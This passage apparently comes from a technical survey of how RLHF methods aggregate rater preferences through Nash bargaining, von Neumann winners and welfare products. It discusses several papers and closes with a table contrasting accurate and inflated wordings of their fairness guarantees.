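Zhong and colleagues compute both a welfare product and a von Neumann winner (the unregularized equilibrium), so the answers differ between parts of their paper. Throughout the paper, the parties are groups of raters. The developer must define and weight these groups in advance, and every comparison is labeled with its group.

The difference matters even though both parts use labels. With the two opposed halves, averaging the parties' win rates produces ties again, so any policy can be a von Neumann winner, but the welfare product rules out always giving A or always giving C. The phrase "explicit collective-welfare guarantees" in the abstract covers the whole framework, but the list of contributions is more precise. It includes a bound on lost welfare for the reward-based method, and a performance guarantee for the von Neumann winner with an analysis of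 its ex post efficiency under extra conditions.

In *S2T-RLHF*, the bargaining parties are the sentences of a single response. A reward model gives the whole response one score. The method estimates each sentence's influence by replacing it with variants and measuring how the score changes. It then divides the score among the sentences with a formula based on the Nash product. If a response has two sentences that affect the score in unrelated ways, and one has three times the influence of the other, the more influential sentence receives three quarters of the score.

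The paper states that it uses Nash bargaining "not for its game-theoretic interpretation" but for convenient properties, such as not depending on the scale of the utilities. It aims for fairness between sentences, so that no important sentence gets too little credit. Any disagreement between raters is resolved in the reward model before credit is divided among the sentences. In the 60/40 population, the method would divide response A's reward among A's sentences, and no division would benefit the minority.

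*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the preference game from two players to any number. The extra players are other policies, often earlier versions of the same model. A reader could mistake them for groups of people, because the paper describes a policy competing against a population and reports better results with heterogeneous annotators. In the version with a convergence proof, all the players share one preference model and use the same policy at equilibrium.

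The training rule in that proof rewards a response for its average win rate against the other players. In the 60/40 population, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is therefore to always give A, regardless of the number of players. Cai and Zheng's game, whose players are also policies, gives the minority's response a share because it uses a different payoff, not because it has more players. Wu and colleagues also propose a version that learns from several sources of preferences, but acknowledge that it lacks formal guarantees.

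None of these three papers appears to apply a bargaining or welfare theorem to an equilibrium. The closest example of confusion is the survey mentioned earlier, which lists the welfare method of Zhong and colleagues as bargaining. Three papers are too few to show how common the confusion is.

### Accurate and inflated wordings

An inflated claim often restates a true theorem but drops a condition or changes who benefits. The wordings below for the equilibrium assume no KL penalty.

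| Construction | Accurate wording | Inflated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | No other policy wins more than half its comparisons with this one, counting all raters together. | No group of raters would prefer another policy. |
| Equilibrium | If no response beats or ties with every other, the policy varies its responses. | The policy preserves minority preferences. |
| Equilibrium | The policy is Pareto efficient by raters' rankings. | Nobody could gain without someone else losing. |
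| Equilibrium | If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, average utility is at least 39% of the best possible. | Every group gets at least 39% of the utility it could have had. |
| Bargaining solution | Each party expects at least as much utility as it would get under the reference policy, which is the disagreement point. | No user is worse off than before. |
| Bargaining solution | Parties in symmetric positions gain equally over the disagreement point. | All groups do equally well. |
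| Welfare product, one factor per rater | Raters who share a favourite worth 1 to each of them have an average utility at least equal to their share of the population. | Each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size. |
| Welfare product, learned from labelled comparisons | With enough suitable comparisons from each party, the policy comes close to the highest product that any deterministic policy can reach. | The training method guarantees a fair model. |
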